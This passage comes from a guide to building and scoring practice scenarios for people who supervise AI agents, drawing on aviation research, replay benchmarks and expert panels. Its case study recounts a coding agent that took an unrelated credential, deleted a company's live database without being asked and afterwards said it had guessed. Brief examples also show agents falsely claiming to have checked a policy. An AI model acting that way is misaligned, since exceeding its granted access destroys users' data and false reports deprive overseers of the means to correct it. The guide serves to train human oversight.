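Discussion is also a good time for an exercise that Klein calls a premortem. Before an agent starts a task, the group imagines that the run has ended in disaster, and everyone spends two minutes writing down why. Kahneman and Klein recommend it to reduce overconfidence, arguing that people think of more criticisms when they treat a failure as certain.

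Overseers could reasonably read their document, supervise a few simulated runs, and then reread it, since some readers in the flying game couldn't use theirs until they had played a little.

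## What makes a practice environment realistic?

A practice environment can't copy an overseer's whole job, so a trainer has to choose which parts to reproduce. The parts worth reproducing are those that improve transfer, the extent to which what people learn in training carries over to their real work.

### Three kinds of fidelity

Fidelity is how closely a simulation resembles the real thing. A trainer can raise or lower three kinds of it separately:

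- Physical fidelity is how closely the simulation looks, sounds and feels like the real setting. For an expense agent, that means the same software on the same sort of screen, perhaps in a noisy office.
- Functional fidelity is how closely it reproduces the information, choices and consequences of the real task. The trainee can open the same receipts and make the same interventions, and these have the same effects.
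- Psychological fidelity is how closely it brings about the attention, thinking and pressure of real work. The trainee is half occupied with something else, expects the agent to be right and cares if a mistake gets through.

The AutoCAMS simulation in the Berlin experiments had little physical fidelity because students worked at a computer, but it had more functional fidelity because their checks and repairs had consequences.

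There is little evidence that physical likeness helps much by itself. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* describes training for illusions that make pilots misjudge how their aircraft is moving. Some pilots found demonstrations of visual illusions realistic and useful, but recreated bodily sensations helped only marginally. One pilot estimated that simulators recreate a bodily illusion convincingly 10 to 15% of the time, and another said that motion is unhelpful when it doesn't match the view. Medical training provides similar but weak evidence, since the virtual patients that did well in Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook's analysis exist only on a screen.

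Pilots' opinions and comparisons between unrelated studies can't show whether lifelike simulators train people better than plain ones. A proper test would give two groups the same scenarios, one group on a plain simulator and the other on a lifelike one. The question matters less for AI agents than for aircraft because the overseer's real job takes place on a screen, which a trainer can copy cheaply.

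### Rehearsed emergencies and unannounced ones

Aviation has better evidence on how to arrange the scenarios. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a high-fidelity simulator. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the society that published the study, all 18 responded correctly to emergencies presented as they had practised them in training. When the same emergencies arose in unfamiliar ways, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors. They knew how to deal with each emergency but had never practised recognising it in another form.

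Casner's team didn't report checking whether the pilots were actually surprised, so unfamiliarity alone might explain the errors. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* describes a more controlled experiment. Twenty pilots practised recovering from eight upsets in a Dutch simulator, then faced the same stall twice. In one run, they knew it would come when they crossed a landmark. In the other, they believed the stall exercises were over and a section on illusions had begun. As the stall set in, the experimenters asked them to rate how sick they felt on a scale beside the throttle levers.

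The researchers checked four steps of the recovery procedure. When surprised, 14 pilots followed fewer steps than when forewarned, six followed the same number, and none followed more. The average drop was 1.35 steps. Still, every pilot recovered the aircraft safely. The practice had also been too short to make them fully proficient, so better-trained pilots might have been less affected by surprise.

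In an experiment published in 2018, several of the same researchers tested whether a different kind of practice would help. Twenty airline pilots each flew 14 short practice runs in an aircraft model that most of them didn't know, with an engine or the rudder failing. For ten pilots, the practice was predictable. The experimenters told them what would fail and how to respond, and repeated each type of failure several times before moving on. For the other ten, the failures alternated, and the timing, the wind and the side of the failing engine varied. Before the first run of each pair, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong. The experimenters explained the failure and the response afterwards, so the pilots had to work out the problem themselves first.

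The test took place at a different airport. One engine lost power during take-off, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Of the other eight pilots with predictable practice, four lost control of the aircraft and four landed somewhere else.

By an exact test, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 0.5% of the time. The size of the gap is much less certain, because the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to nearly 100% after varied practice and from 3% to 56% after predictable practice. The researchers had moved two instructors and another experienced pilot into the predictable group to balance the two groups, which shouldn't have favoured varied practice.

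Both groups used the same simulator, which combined a jet-style cockpit with the flight behaviour of a light propeller aircraft. The difference in landings therefore came from how the practice was arranged rather than from physical fidelity. The pilots with varied practice took longer to identify failures during training, so a trainer who judged the courses by performance in practice might have chosen the worse one.

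The experiment changed variety and predictability together, so it can't show which mattered more. Varied practice also brought no detectable benefit when the pilots met an unrelated problem, a speed indicator giving false readings. Pilots who had practised this way took 118 seconds on average to name the fault, against 136 seconds for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. They had learned to handle engine and rudder trouble in new forms, but there is no sign that they got better at handling surprises in general. Similarly, the Berlin students became wary of the function they had seen fail but kept trusting the other.

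There is some evidence that people can learn a general skill for handling startling events. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which Gillen gave some of 40 two-pilot crews brief training on managing the moments after such an event. Trained crews did equally well in a low-altitude and a high-altitude scenario, which he took as a sign that the training applies broadly. He said research should also test how long the effect lasts.

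For overseers of agents, surprise probably matters more than startle. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports on flight scenarios that used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots, and rare, unfamiliar or puzzling ones to surprise them. Agents' mistakes tend to be the second kind. A trainer doesn't need loud alarms, but shouldn't tell trainees beforehand that an exercise is about split bills. The details can also vary, so the bill might be for a hotel in one run and for software in the next, with the two halves filed by different routes.

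Varied practice won't cover everything either. In *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) argue that advanced aircraft have too many possible states for checklists to cover, and that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. Both points seem likely to apply to AI agents.

### The screen, the tools and what happens next

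There is no comparable experiment on overseers of AI agents, so trainers have to reason about which features of the job matter. Functional fidelity starts with the real approval screen and the real logs, because part of the skill is finding evidence in them. If the real prompt cuts off a long command after two lines, the practice prompt should do the same. Trainees who learn from a trainer's tidy summaries won't have the habit of opening the full command. The *Human Contributions to Safety Data Testbed Flight Simulation Study* collected data on how crews handle disturbances. It used scenarios from incident reports, supplied dispatch paperwork and had pilots use their own company tablets, but it didn't measure what these details added.

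The agent's tools should change a simulated world. If the trainee withdraws a claim, it should disappear from the expense system, and if she lets a payment through, the balance should fall. She can then check the agent's report against the system, undo a step or finish the job by hand. With fixed screenshots she can only approve or refuse, so she gets no practice in correcting an agent or taking over from it.

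A practice environment has to give the trainee real choices. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a delivery drone through ten recorded 40-second flights. Thirty seconds into each flight, a sound signalled a critical situation. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and participants had up to seven seconds to choose an action. Depending on the group, an AI system let them choose from all six actions, or from four, two or one.

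The last flight ended in a crash whatever people chose, and those with one option felt less responsible for it than those with more. Having six options rather than two made no detectable difference. People could always reject every action, but did so less than 2% of the time, probably because rejecting didn't solve anything. An exercise in which approval is the only workable response might weaken a trainee's sense of responsibility in the same way. The experiment did not test whether people learned more when they felt responsible.

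A practice environment should let the consequences of a trainee's decisions unfold. *Naval casualty management training using human patient simulators* describes courses in which instructors could depart from the script when a trainee made a questionable decision, and the operator changed the mannequin's symptoms accordingly. A trainee who gave a burns patient too much fluid could then have to treat the fluid in his lungs. Likewise, an overseer who lets an agent misread the refund policy at its third step could discover wrong refunds an hour later and have to trace them back to the misreading. If the exercise ends with a verdict on each decision, she doesn't practise tracing errors to their source.

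Some outcomes in practice should be misleading, as they are at work, where a careless approval often does no harm. The trainer then has to judge the decision by what the trainee could have known at the time, and share that judgement with her.

### The rest of the working day

Most simulations leave out the long, boring stretches when nothing goes wrong. In the drone experiment, every flight ran into trouble after thirty seconds, and a sound alerted people to it. That suits a study of responsibility, but a trainee who practised this way would learn to choose a response without learning to notice a problem. With long uneventful stretches, she can learn to keep looking, or at least find out that she has stopped. These stretches take up much of her time, and the right amount depends on how rare failures should be.

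Klößner, Belo and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent support for Human Oversight*, show why noticing is hard even on a clear screen. Their simulated display has eight values for each of four drones. A computer model of a viewer looks at one value at a time, so it needs at least 32 glances to refresh them all, and its record of each value goes out of date between glances. The model stands in for a person while software learns which values to highlight, and the researchers have yet to test the result on real people. Someone supervising four AI agents has the same difficulty, because her knowledge of the other three goes out of date while she reads one agent's log.

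The exercise should include competing work, because people monitor less closely when they have other things to do. The side tasks in AutoCAMS provided this. The stall experiment used the sickness question to draw pilots' eyes away from the displays, and pilots remarked that the distraction was very realistic. An employee practising with the expense agent could answer her ordinary email at the same time. Without other work, she will probably read the whole log, which she won't do on the job, and her score will overstate how well she would oversee the agent there.

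*FleetScape* (2026) combines competing tasks with a test of awareness. Participants supervised 5, 10 or 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings in a city centre, while launching recharged drones, rerouting others and sometimes flying one by hand. The facilitator paused the simulation at three set points in each session to test what participants had understood, such as why particular drones had stopped. One pause came during normal flight, so a pause didn't necessarily mean something was wrong. Another came during a GPS error, and the third when a GPS error coincided with drones returning to land. A trainer could pause an agent's run in the same way and ask the trainee which claims the agent has filed and why the hotel bill is stuck.

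Under time pressure, people learn to choose what to check. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check a language model's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the kinds of mistake the model tended to make, or to concentrate on borderline cases. The workshops were about designing interfaces, and they don't show which approach caught more errors.

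Practice should have the same time pressure as the job. A manager who approves refunds while customers wait needs to practice against a clock, but a countdown would teach someone who reviews finished reports on Friday afternoon to rush.

### An agent that is hard to read

Real instructions have gaps. A refund policy may allow returns within 30 days without specifying whether the period starts at the order or the delivery. If every rule in the exercise is complete, the trainee can look up the answer to every case and never has to ask a question or escalate. The gaps belong in the agent's task, not in the trainee's role. Participants in the grading workshops wanted to know clearly what they were responsible for, and confusion about that would teach them nothing about agents.

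The agent should explain its wrong actions as confidently and plausibly as its sound ones. Misleading explanations lowered the accuracy of the medical students in Teng and colleagues' trial, so overseers need practice against them. If a trainer writes the explanations for the planted errors and a language model writes the rest, the trainee may learn to recognise the trainer's style. Having the same model write both reduces that risk. A trainee who practises without any explanations would first meet a persuasive agent at work.

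The agent's failures should occur in different functions, as the Berlin researchers recommended. An expense agent might misread a receipt in one run, email the wrong person in another, and in a third report that it checked a policy it never opened.

The chapter on training in the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) similarly recommends that teams train with both accurate and inaccurate AI so that they can cope when the system fails. It suggests that perturbation training, in which an instructor disrupts a task so that the team has to adapt, may suit this purpose. This method has sometimes worked better for human teams than cross-training, in which members learn one another's jobs. The committee found no training resources made specifically for teams of people and AI, and it lists as an open question when to train for variety and when to train for a standard procedure. The 2018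 pilot experiment suggests that training can combine the two, since the pilots with varied practice also learned a set response to each failure.

Some of the accurate runs should also look suspicious, because otherwise a trainee who pauses everything odd will score perfectly. Two hotel claims for the same night might belong to two colleagues, and a bill just under the cap might be what the room cost. The trainee has to open the booking to find out, and sometimes she will hold up a legitimate claim. A course without such cases could have the same effect as the imaginary course A, and its trainer couldn't detect the problem, because measuring a useful false-alarm rate requires sound actions that tempt people to step in.

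### Recordings, live agents or a mixture

A trainer can play back a recorded run, let a live language model work in a simulated company, or combine the two. No experiment seems to have compared these as ways of training overseers, so the table is based on how each one works.

| | Recorded run | Live agent | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Every trainee sees the same run | No two runs are quite alike | The recorded part repeats and the rest varies |
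| Cost | Mostly at the start, to find, check and label the run | In every session, to run the agent and judge what it did | Both, but with less to judge each time |
| Surprise | High until trainees compare notes | High, sometimes for the trainer too | High, at a moment the trainer chooses |
| Response to an intervention | None, or a few prepared branches | Whatever the model does | Genuine after the recording ends |

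Recordings work well for tests. Faas, Uth and colleagues could compare their groups because everyone watched the same ten flights. Recordings also take less expert time per trainee as more people use them. If an expert spends three hours labelling a run and 200 people practise on it, that is less than a minute of expert time per trainee. If the same 200 people each practised with a live agent and an expert spent an hour judging each session, the judging would take 200 hours.

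A recording doesn't react to the trainee. If she asks why one hotel stay became two claims, the agent can't answer, and if she corrects it, the run goes on as though she hadn't, so she practises only detection. Recordings also go out of date. The National Academies' committee warns that training will need constant reassessment as AI systems acquire new skills, and a recording from last year shows the mistakes agents made then. After enough sessions, trainees may also remember that the third run has the duplicate taxi receipt, and the exercise becomes the kind of predictable drill that the 747 pilots had mastered.

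A live agent gives trainees the best practice in correcting and taking over, because it answers questions and may respond to a correction by apologising, arguing, or making a different mistake. But it doesn't fail on request, so a trainee may supervise many runs without meeting a serious mistake, and if one does occur, both she and the trainer may miss it.

A mixture can start with a recording that brings every trainee to the same point, with the split bill ready to file, and then switch to a live model. The trainer can score everyone's first decision the same way and discuss the rest individually. The naval instructors did roughly this, with a fixed opening and freedom after it. A reasonable order would be recordings first, to teach recognition, then mixtures, to practise interventions, and finally some fully live runs, when the trainee can cope with problems that nobody planned.

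### A checklist for trainers

In this checklist, "tested" means an experiment compared people who trained with and without the feature. "Inferred" means the case for the feature rests on reasoning or on evidence about something other than training.

| Does the practice environment have this? | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that come unannounced and in varied forms | Tested, with pilots | Nine of ten landed safely, against two of ten; variety and predictability changed together |
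| Failures in different functions | Partly tested | Students who met one kind of failure gained little against another; no one has trained people on every kind |
| The real approval screen and logs | Inferred | Practice in finding the evidence |
| Tools that change a simulated world | Inferred | Practice in undoing and taking over |
| Real choices at each decision | Inferred | Affected how responsible people felt |
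| Consequences that unfold | Inferred | Used in naval medical training |
| Long uneventful stretches | Inferred | Practice in noticing without an alarm |
| Competing work | Inferred | A standard part of AutoCAMS, but present for every group |
| Time pressure that matches the job | Inferred | Practice in choosing what to check |
| Gaps in the agent's instructions | Inferred | Practice in asking and escalating |
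| Confident, plausible explanations for wrong actions | Inferred | Misleading explanations lowered students' accuracy |
| Good runs that look suspicious | Inferred | Needed to measure false alarms |
| Recorded runs first and live agents later | Inferred | Recordings repeat; live agents respond |

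## How is a practice scenario built and scored?

Real incidents make good scenarios because they supply details that a trainer wouldn't think to invent. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, and the hosting company, Railway, have both published accounts, so a trainer can compare them.

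### What happened at PocketOS

The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. As Crane explains in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the software where developers test changes. When it ran into login details that didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.

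To delete the volume, the agent needed an API token, a kind of password that lets a program give commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but it also allowed volumes to be deleted. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds.

The volume held the live data and its own backups, and the newest other copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. The outage lasted more than 30 hours, according to Farrant (2026) in *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds*. Railway eventually restored the data, and its chief executive told ABC News that this took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor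 goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says Railway never warned him how powerful it was. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process didn't make it obvious which one to pick. Both companies have reputations to protect, and neither Cursor nor Anthropic had commented when Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported the recovery. A scenario doesn't depend on who was to blame, because on either account the agent used a powerful token from another job to delete something it had not identified.

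When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Models' explanations of their own actions are unreliable, so a trainer can use this guess as a plausible mistake in a scenario without treating it as the established cause of the deletion.

### From incident to lab

The agent at PocketOS acted before anyone knew, so nobody had a decision to make. The trainer therefore has to add one and build the rest of the lab around it.

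| Part of the lab | What the trainer sets up |
|---|---|
| Goal | The agent must get the staging version of a booking system to log in to its database again. |
| Permitted scope | It may read and change staging code and settings. It may not touch the live system, use credentials from other jobs or delete anything unless the owner asks. |
| Simulated world | A pretend hosting service has a staging and a live environment, storage volumes, tokens, backups, help pages and a booking screen that stops working if its database disappears. |
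| Decision point | The agent asks to delete a volume, which the request identifies only by a string of letters and numbers. |
| Interventions | The overseer can allow the deletion, ask about it, correct the agent, pause or stop it, take over, or escalate to the owner. |

The lab could also have an earlier decision point. In a version where the trainee watches the agent work, the first sign of trouble would come when the agent starts searching unrelated files for a token. She would have more time to react then than after the deletion begins.

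At the decision point, the trainee should be able to open everything that a careful overseer could have opened in April, including help pages. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer whose database volume disappeared on 13 April asked for it back on Railway's support forum. In that thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that deletions through the API were immediate and permanent. The 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made on the dashboard. An overseer who knew the dashboard might well have thought she could undo the agent's deletion.

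The trainee could not have known from those help pages that Railway also kept backups off site, which Abdelwahab revealed afterwards. The trainer should therefore mark her as right to stop the deletion, even though Railway eventually recovered the data.

If she allows the deletion, the exercise can continue with the situation Crane faced that Saturday. Customers are at the desk, the bookings are gone, and she has to rebuild them from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails, as he did.

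### A twin in which the deletion is fine

A trainee who saw only the scenario above could learn to refuse every deletion. She also needs a matching scenario in which the agent makes the same request in the same words, but the request is justified.

| What she can open | Original | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| The task | Repair the login; says nothing about deleting | Repair the login and delete the old staging volume |
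| The token | Comes from a file for another job | Issued by the owner for this task |
| The volume | The live booking database uses it | Nothing has used it for a month |
| Backups | Inside the volume | A tested copy is stored elsewhere |
| The agent's explanation | "This staging volume has outdated credentials" | The same |

The twin has a weakness, because every fact except the explanation changes at once. A trainee could get both versions right by looking at the token and nothing else. Changing the facts separately prevents this. If the trainer varies just two of them, whether the owner asked for the deletion and whether the volume holds live data, there are four versions:

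- The owner asked, and the volume is disposable. The overseer should allow the deletion.
- Nobody asked, and the volume is disposable. The deletion would do no damage, but the agent has gone beyond its task, and she should refuse it or ask the owner.
- The owner asked for the staging volume to go, but the agent has picked the live one. Permission covers the job and not this action, so she should stop it.
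- Nobody asked, and the volume holds live data. This is the PocketOS case.

The third version is the hardest, since the paperwork is in order and only the volume's details reveal the mistake.

A trainer can also vary the stakes. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that customers could now reverse API deletions for 48 hours too. In the earlier example of a $200,000 storage volume, a $50 check was worthwhile if the chance of an error exceeded one in 4,000. If the overseer could recover 99% of the loss, only $2,000 would remain at risk, and the threshold would rise to one in 40. A trainee who had practised only the April version would keep treating every deletion as catastrophic.

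By the time of ABC's report, Crane's post had 6.8 million views, so some trainees will recognise the story and know the answer. The trainer can disguise it by changing the details, for example by having an agent for a chain of dental clinics propose to clear a folder of X-rays.

### A world that resets

To show a trainee what her intervention changed, the trainer has to rerun the same moment with and without it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this for language models. It is a standard test, or benchmark, of whether one model can repair another's mistakes, either by examining a failed run afterwards or by watching a run live.

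The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop with customers, orders, refunds, support tickets, policy documents and three warehouses. The agents, which the paper calls workers, get tasks such as paying a customer the compensation due for late deliveries. The tasks contain traps: an outdated policy next to the current one, a second customer with the same name, a false claim in the support ticket, or a memo with a dull title that changes the promised delivery dates because of a strike. At the end of each run, a program compares the shop's records with the correct result, down to the cent.

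OpsWorld is deterministic, so the same actions always produce the same results. The program can therefore return to any point in a recorded run by repeating the actions up to it. It checks that every response matches the recording exactly, and only then tries something new.

In the live test, the run pauses at a checkpoint before each action the agent can't undo: a refund, a cancellation, an email, a stock adjustment or the final declaration that the task is done. A run has 17 checkpoints on average. At each one, a supervising model is shown everything so far and either lets the agent proceed or replaces the pending action with another. It can intervene only once per run. Some runs would succeed without intervention, and the supervising model isn't told which ones.

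Scoring an intervention takes these steps:

1. The program restores the world to the moment before the pending action.
2. It carries out the supervisor's action, shows the agent the result, and lets the agent finish the task alone. It does this five times, because the agent won't behave identically each time.
3. It restores the same moment again and does the same five times with the agent's original action.
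4. It subtracts the second success rate from the first, in percentage points, and takes off 5 points for the interruption.

Step 3 matters because agents sometimes recover without help. In a separate check, the program picked a random step in failed runs and repeated the agent's own action. The agent then succeeded 27.7% of the time. Without this comparison, a supervisor would get credit for recoveries it didn't cause.

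One failed run shows how much the result can depend on the intervention. An agent had paid a customer compensation but sent an incorrect email about it. Thirteen models examined the run, and nine proposed a new email at step 43. With each of these emails, the agent succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one of five with its original email. Another model changed the refund at step 42. The agent then failed all five attempts, compared with three successes in five when it repeated its original refund.

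### What a trainee could learn from a replay

Canale and Soulis built ReplayRCA to test models. Using it to train people is only a proposal and would need some changes, but the same principle applies. Suppose three trainees each face the storage volume scenario and its twin. All the figures are invented.

| Trainee | Version | What she or he does | Successes with that action | Successes with the agent's own | Score after the 5-point charge |
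|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Original | Makes the agent open the volume's details | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +75 |
| Dana | Twin | The same | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −5 |
| Omar | Original | Makes the agent reread its task | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +15 |
| Omar | Twin | Makes it restart the staging system instead of deleting | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | −65 |
| Ruth | Original | Allows the deletion | – | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Ruth | Twin | Allows the deletion | – | 5 of 5 | 0 |

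Dana and Omar both noticed a problem with the first deletion, so a test that scored only whether they noticed would rate them equally. But the replays show that Omar's intervention barely helped. In four out of five, the agent reread the task, still mistook the volume for the staging one, and deleted it. In the twin, Dana's unnecessary check did little harm, while Omar's intervention broke a run that was going well.

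Ruth got the same score for allowing the destruction of a live database as for correctly allowing a harmless deletion, because the method measures only what an intervention changes. To correct this flaw, trainers would have to show her the outcome as well as the score, and count her catches and false alarms separately.

The penalty for interrupting should equal the pausing threshold, expressed in points. With a five-point penalty, an intervention breaks even if it raises the chance of success by five percentage points, which is right when a failure is 20 times as bad as an interruption. The penalty should be 10 points for the refund outside policy and 0.025 for the unrecoverable storage volume. Canale and Soulis tried penalties of 0, 5, 10 and 20 points, and their five supervisors finished in the same order each time, but an overseer trained with too high a penalty would become reluctant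 to intervene.

Five repetitions give only a rough measurement. If an intervention had no effect and the agent succeeded half the time either way, the two sets of five would still differ by two or more successes about a third of the time. Canale and Soulis reduced this problem by keeping only failures that the agent rarely recovered from (at most one success in five) and successes that it nearly always repeated. Even then, when one model examined the same 62 failures twice, its two scores for each failure differed by 21 points on average, partly because it sometimes chose a different step. A trainer shouldn't tell someone that she has poor judgement based on one replay.

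People would also need more freedom than the models had. A supervisor in ReplayRCA can't write to the agent, because the researchers wanted to stop it from passing on a complete plan. Human overseers correct agents in words, so they should practise doing so. A person can also look something up herself while the agent waits, whereas the supervising model could only use its one intervention to make the agent look it up. Replays also can't score the decision to refer a case to the owner unless the lab simulates an owner who answers.

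Suitable failures may be hard to collect. Canale and Soulis used 62 failures, which came from 792 attempts by the agents. When they tried to collect more from a stronger agent, none of its 210 attempts produced a failure that met their standard. Trainers with a good agent may have to plant errors instead.

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulator in which qualified air traffic controllers can watch an AI agent direct simulated aircraft, question it, intervene and replay the run. The simulator also reproduces the assessment course that trainee controllers must pass, typically after five months of full-time instruction. However, it is meant to train and assess the AI agents, not the people watching them.

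*From Control to Foresight* (2026) proposes showing people simulated outcomes before they decide. This could help with real work, but in training it would spare the trainee from working out the consequences herself. She should therefore see the outcomes only after she has decided, unless the software she will use at work provides such previews.

### Explaining a failure and preventing one

One result from ReplayRCA is a reason for caution about training overseers by having them study failed runs and say where things went wrong. This method seems natural because companies usually review incidents the same way.

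Four models were tested on the same 62 failing runs, both as live supervisors and at repairing the failures afterwards. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing failures afterwards, raising the agent's success rate by 45.2 percentage points. As a live supervisor it raised the rate by only 30.6 points, the smallest improvement of the five supervisors. The 14.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but its true size could be anywhere from 5 to 23 points. The other three models did about as well live as they did afterwards, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol.

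The live supervisor's problem was the type and timing of its interventions. It intervened in all 62 failing runs and in only 3 of the 25 that were going to succeed, so it would do very well on a test that counted catches and false alarms for each run. But it tended to step in early, about a third of the way through, and 81% of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. Canale and Soulis point out that an early reminder leaves the later decision to the agent, which can make the same mistake anyway. Waiting until the end doesn't solve the problem either, because the same model's after-the-fact score fell by 17.1 points when the researchers let it change only the final step of each failed run.

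Reviews may mislead human training in the same way. A reviewer knows that something went wrong and can trace the run back from the damage. An overseer doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and most of the time there isn't. People also tend to see an outcome as more predictable once they know it, which is called hindsight bias. Someone who reads about PocketOS will notice the borrowed token at once, and may conclude that they would have noticed it during routine work. None of this is direct evidence about people, since the experiment tested models.

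Reviews are still useful for training. The neonatal nurses' cues came from careful questioning about past cases, and a review could show trainees that a borrowed token is a warning sign. But choosing or judging overseers by how well they review would be a mistake. A trainer can make reviews more like the job by stopping the recording at each checkpoint, hiding the outcome, and including runs that went well.

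### Scoring when the experts disagree

Replays work when a program can check the final result. But many of an overseer's decisions depend on how much risk or delay is acceptable, and Turan argues that there is no ground truth about which agent actions are risky. For these decisions, a trainer can use a panel of experienced overseers. Each panellist sees the same evidence as the trainee, works alone without knowing the outcome, and records a choice and a reason.

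The trainer then keeps all the panellists' answers instead of choosing one as correct. A simple way to score a trainee is to divide the number of panellists who made the same choice as her by the number who made the most popular choice. Medical educators score some tests of clinical judgement this way. The table shows invented answers from a panel of ten. In the borderline version, the owner asked two weeks ago for old staging storage to be removed, nothing has used the volume for eight days, and the newest copy is a month old.

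| Version | Allow | Check first | Refuse | Credit for "check first" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Borderline | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Original | 0 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |

In the borderline version, a trainee who allows the deletion gets 0.8, which seems fair because four of the ten experts agree with her. But if the test contained only cases like this one, a trainee who always checks first would get full marks without reading any evidence. The same strategy would average 0.56 over all three versions. The test therefore needs clear cases, including some where checking is a waste of time.

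High agreement with a panel doesn't guarantee effective interventions. When Canale and Soulis ranked their 13 models by how often each chose the step that most of the others chose, GPT-6 Astra came first. It came eighth when ranked by how much it repaired, although the researchers warn that the differences between the models are too small for a reliable ranking. Interventions at the most popular step raised the agent's success rate by 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 for interventions elsewhere, so agreement is evidence of a good choice, but some less popular choices are also good.

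The recorded reasons show why the panellists disagree. If three of them allowed the deletion because they had not opened the volume's details, the trainer can show them the fact they missed and ask again. If all the panellists saw the same facts but differ on whether a month-old copy is good enough, they disagree about how much loss to accept. The company should settle that in its policy, and until it does, the trainer shouldn't mark either side wrong.

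Panels and replays can disagree. A trainee might make the choice most experts would make and see the agent fail in every replay, or approve something reckless that turns out well. The panel is better for judging whether she should have stepped in, because it works from what was knowable at the time, while replays are better for judging how well she stepped in. Neither should settle whether the agent's actions were authorised. A program that checks only the final state would pass an agent that repaired the login with a borrowed token, so the trainer has to check the log separately for unauthorised actions.

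All this comes together in the debrief, the discussion after an exercise. It borrows from ShadowBox, and a sensible order would be:

1. The trainee's own record: what she chose, why, and what she had opened by then.
2. The panel's distribution and reasons, including those of the minority.
3. The replays, which show what her intervention changed.
4. The twin, or another version with one fact changed, for her to decide.

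The outcome comes late because the trainee would probably judge her decision by the empty booking screen if she saw it first. This order is a suggestion based on how hindsight affects judgement, and nobody appears to have tested it with overseers.

### What companies already sell

At least two companies market practice environments for people who supervise agents. Strata, which sells software for managing identities and permissions, has a sandbox where staff practise approving or refusing agents' requests, such as those for payments and legal agreements. The software logs every decision. Strata recommends briefings before risky runs, debriefs without blame, and a checklist in place of a bare "Approve?" button. Using the checklist, the approver has to confirm the action's purpose, the data behind it, the chain of permissions, how much damage the action could do and how to reverse it.

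Three of those five questions would have exposed the PocketOS deletion if someone had looked up the answers instead of accepting the agent's. This makes them more useful than a general instruction to verify, which changed nothing in Skitka's experiment. But an overseer who must answer all five for every request may soon tick them automatically.

Strata also suggests time limits that depend on risk: 15 seconds for low-risk actions, two minutes for access to personal data and 15 minutes for payments, after which the system refuses the request. These limits are useful for practising under pressure, but someone or something has to decide how risky each action is. An agent that mistakes a live volume for a staging one could submit its request under the 15-second limit.

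SimSpace sells cyber ranges, which are realistic copies of a company's network where security staff practise against simulated attacks. Its *Building Trust Between Human Analysts and AI Agents Through Repeated Exercises* describes exercises in which analysts work alongside AI agents. The analysts replay known incidents, face misleading signals and do drills that require them to switch between deferring to the agent, verifying its work and overriding it. Afterwards, they trace the decisions together. Several of these features, such as varied failures and practice in overriding the agent as well as detecting failures, match what the research suggests.

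The company claims that repeated exercises bring "measurable improvements in detection accuracy, response times, and handoff quality", but gives no figures. It advises managers to track how often analysts override the agent, which on its own measures only how readily they step in. It also recommends tracking false positives and false negatives, which would be more informative if the trainer knew the right answer in each case.

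Neither company's account includes results for trainees. Strata cites aviation, where it says that training crews to brief, challenge and debrief one another reduced accidents. Its sandbox logs are meant to prove to auditors that people practised. The logs can show that a trainee refused a payment, but not whether she was right to refuse it or would refuse the next one. A buyer could ask how many problems trainees caught and how many false alarms they raised on scenarios they had never seen, along with the same figures for colleagues who spent the time reading instead.

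## How often should failures appear, and how long does the skill last?

A good agent makes few serious mistakes, so people training to oversee it rarely get to practise catching one. If one action in 500 is wrong, a practice session of 100 decisions has only an 18% chance of containing a wrong action. A trainee who needs to see 20 failures would have to judge about 10,000 actions, which takes 42 hours at 15 seconds each. If the trainer raises the error rate to one in ten, the trainee needs about 200 actions, which takes 50 minutes.

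The faster course may teach her the wrong threshold. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, then by the earlier formula she should pause the agent during the course when the evidence is at least nine times likelier to come from a wrong action than from a sound one. At work, with one error in 500, the evidence should be at least 499 times likelier. A trainee who has adapted well to the course would therefore stop the agent far too readily at work.

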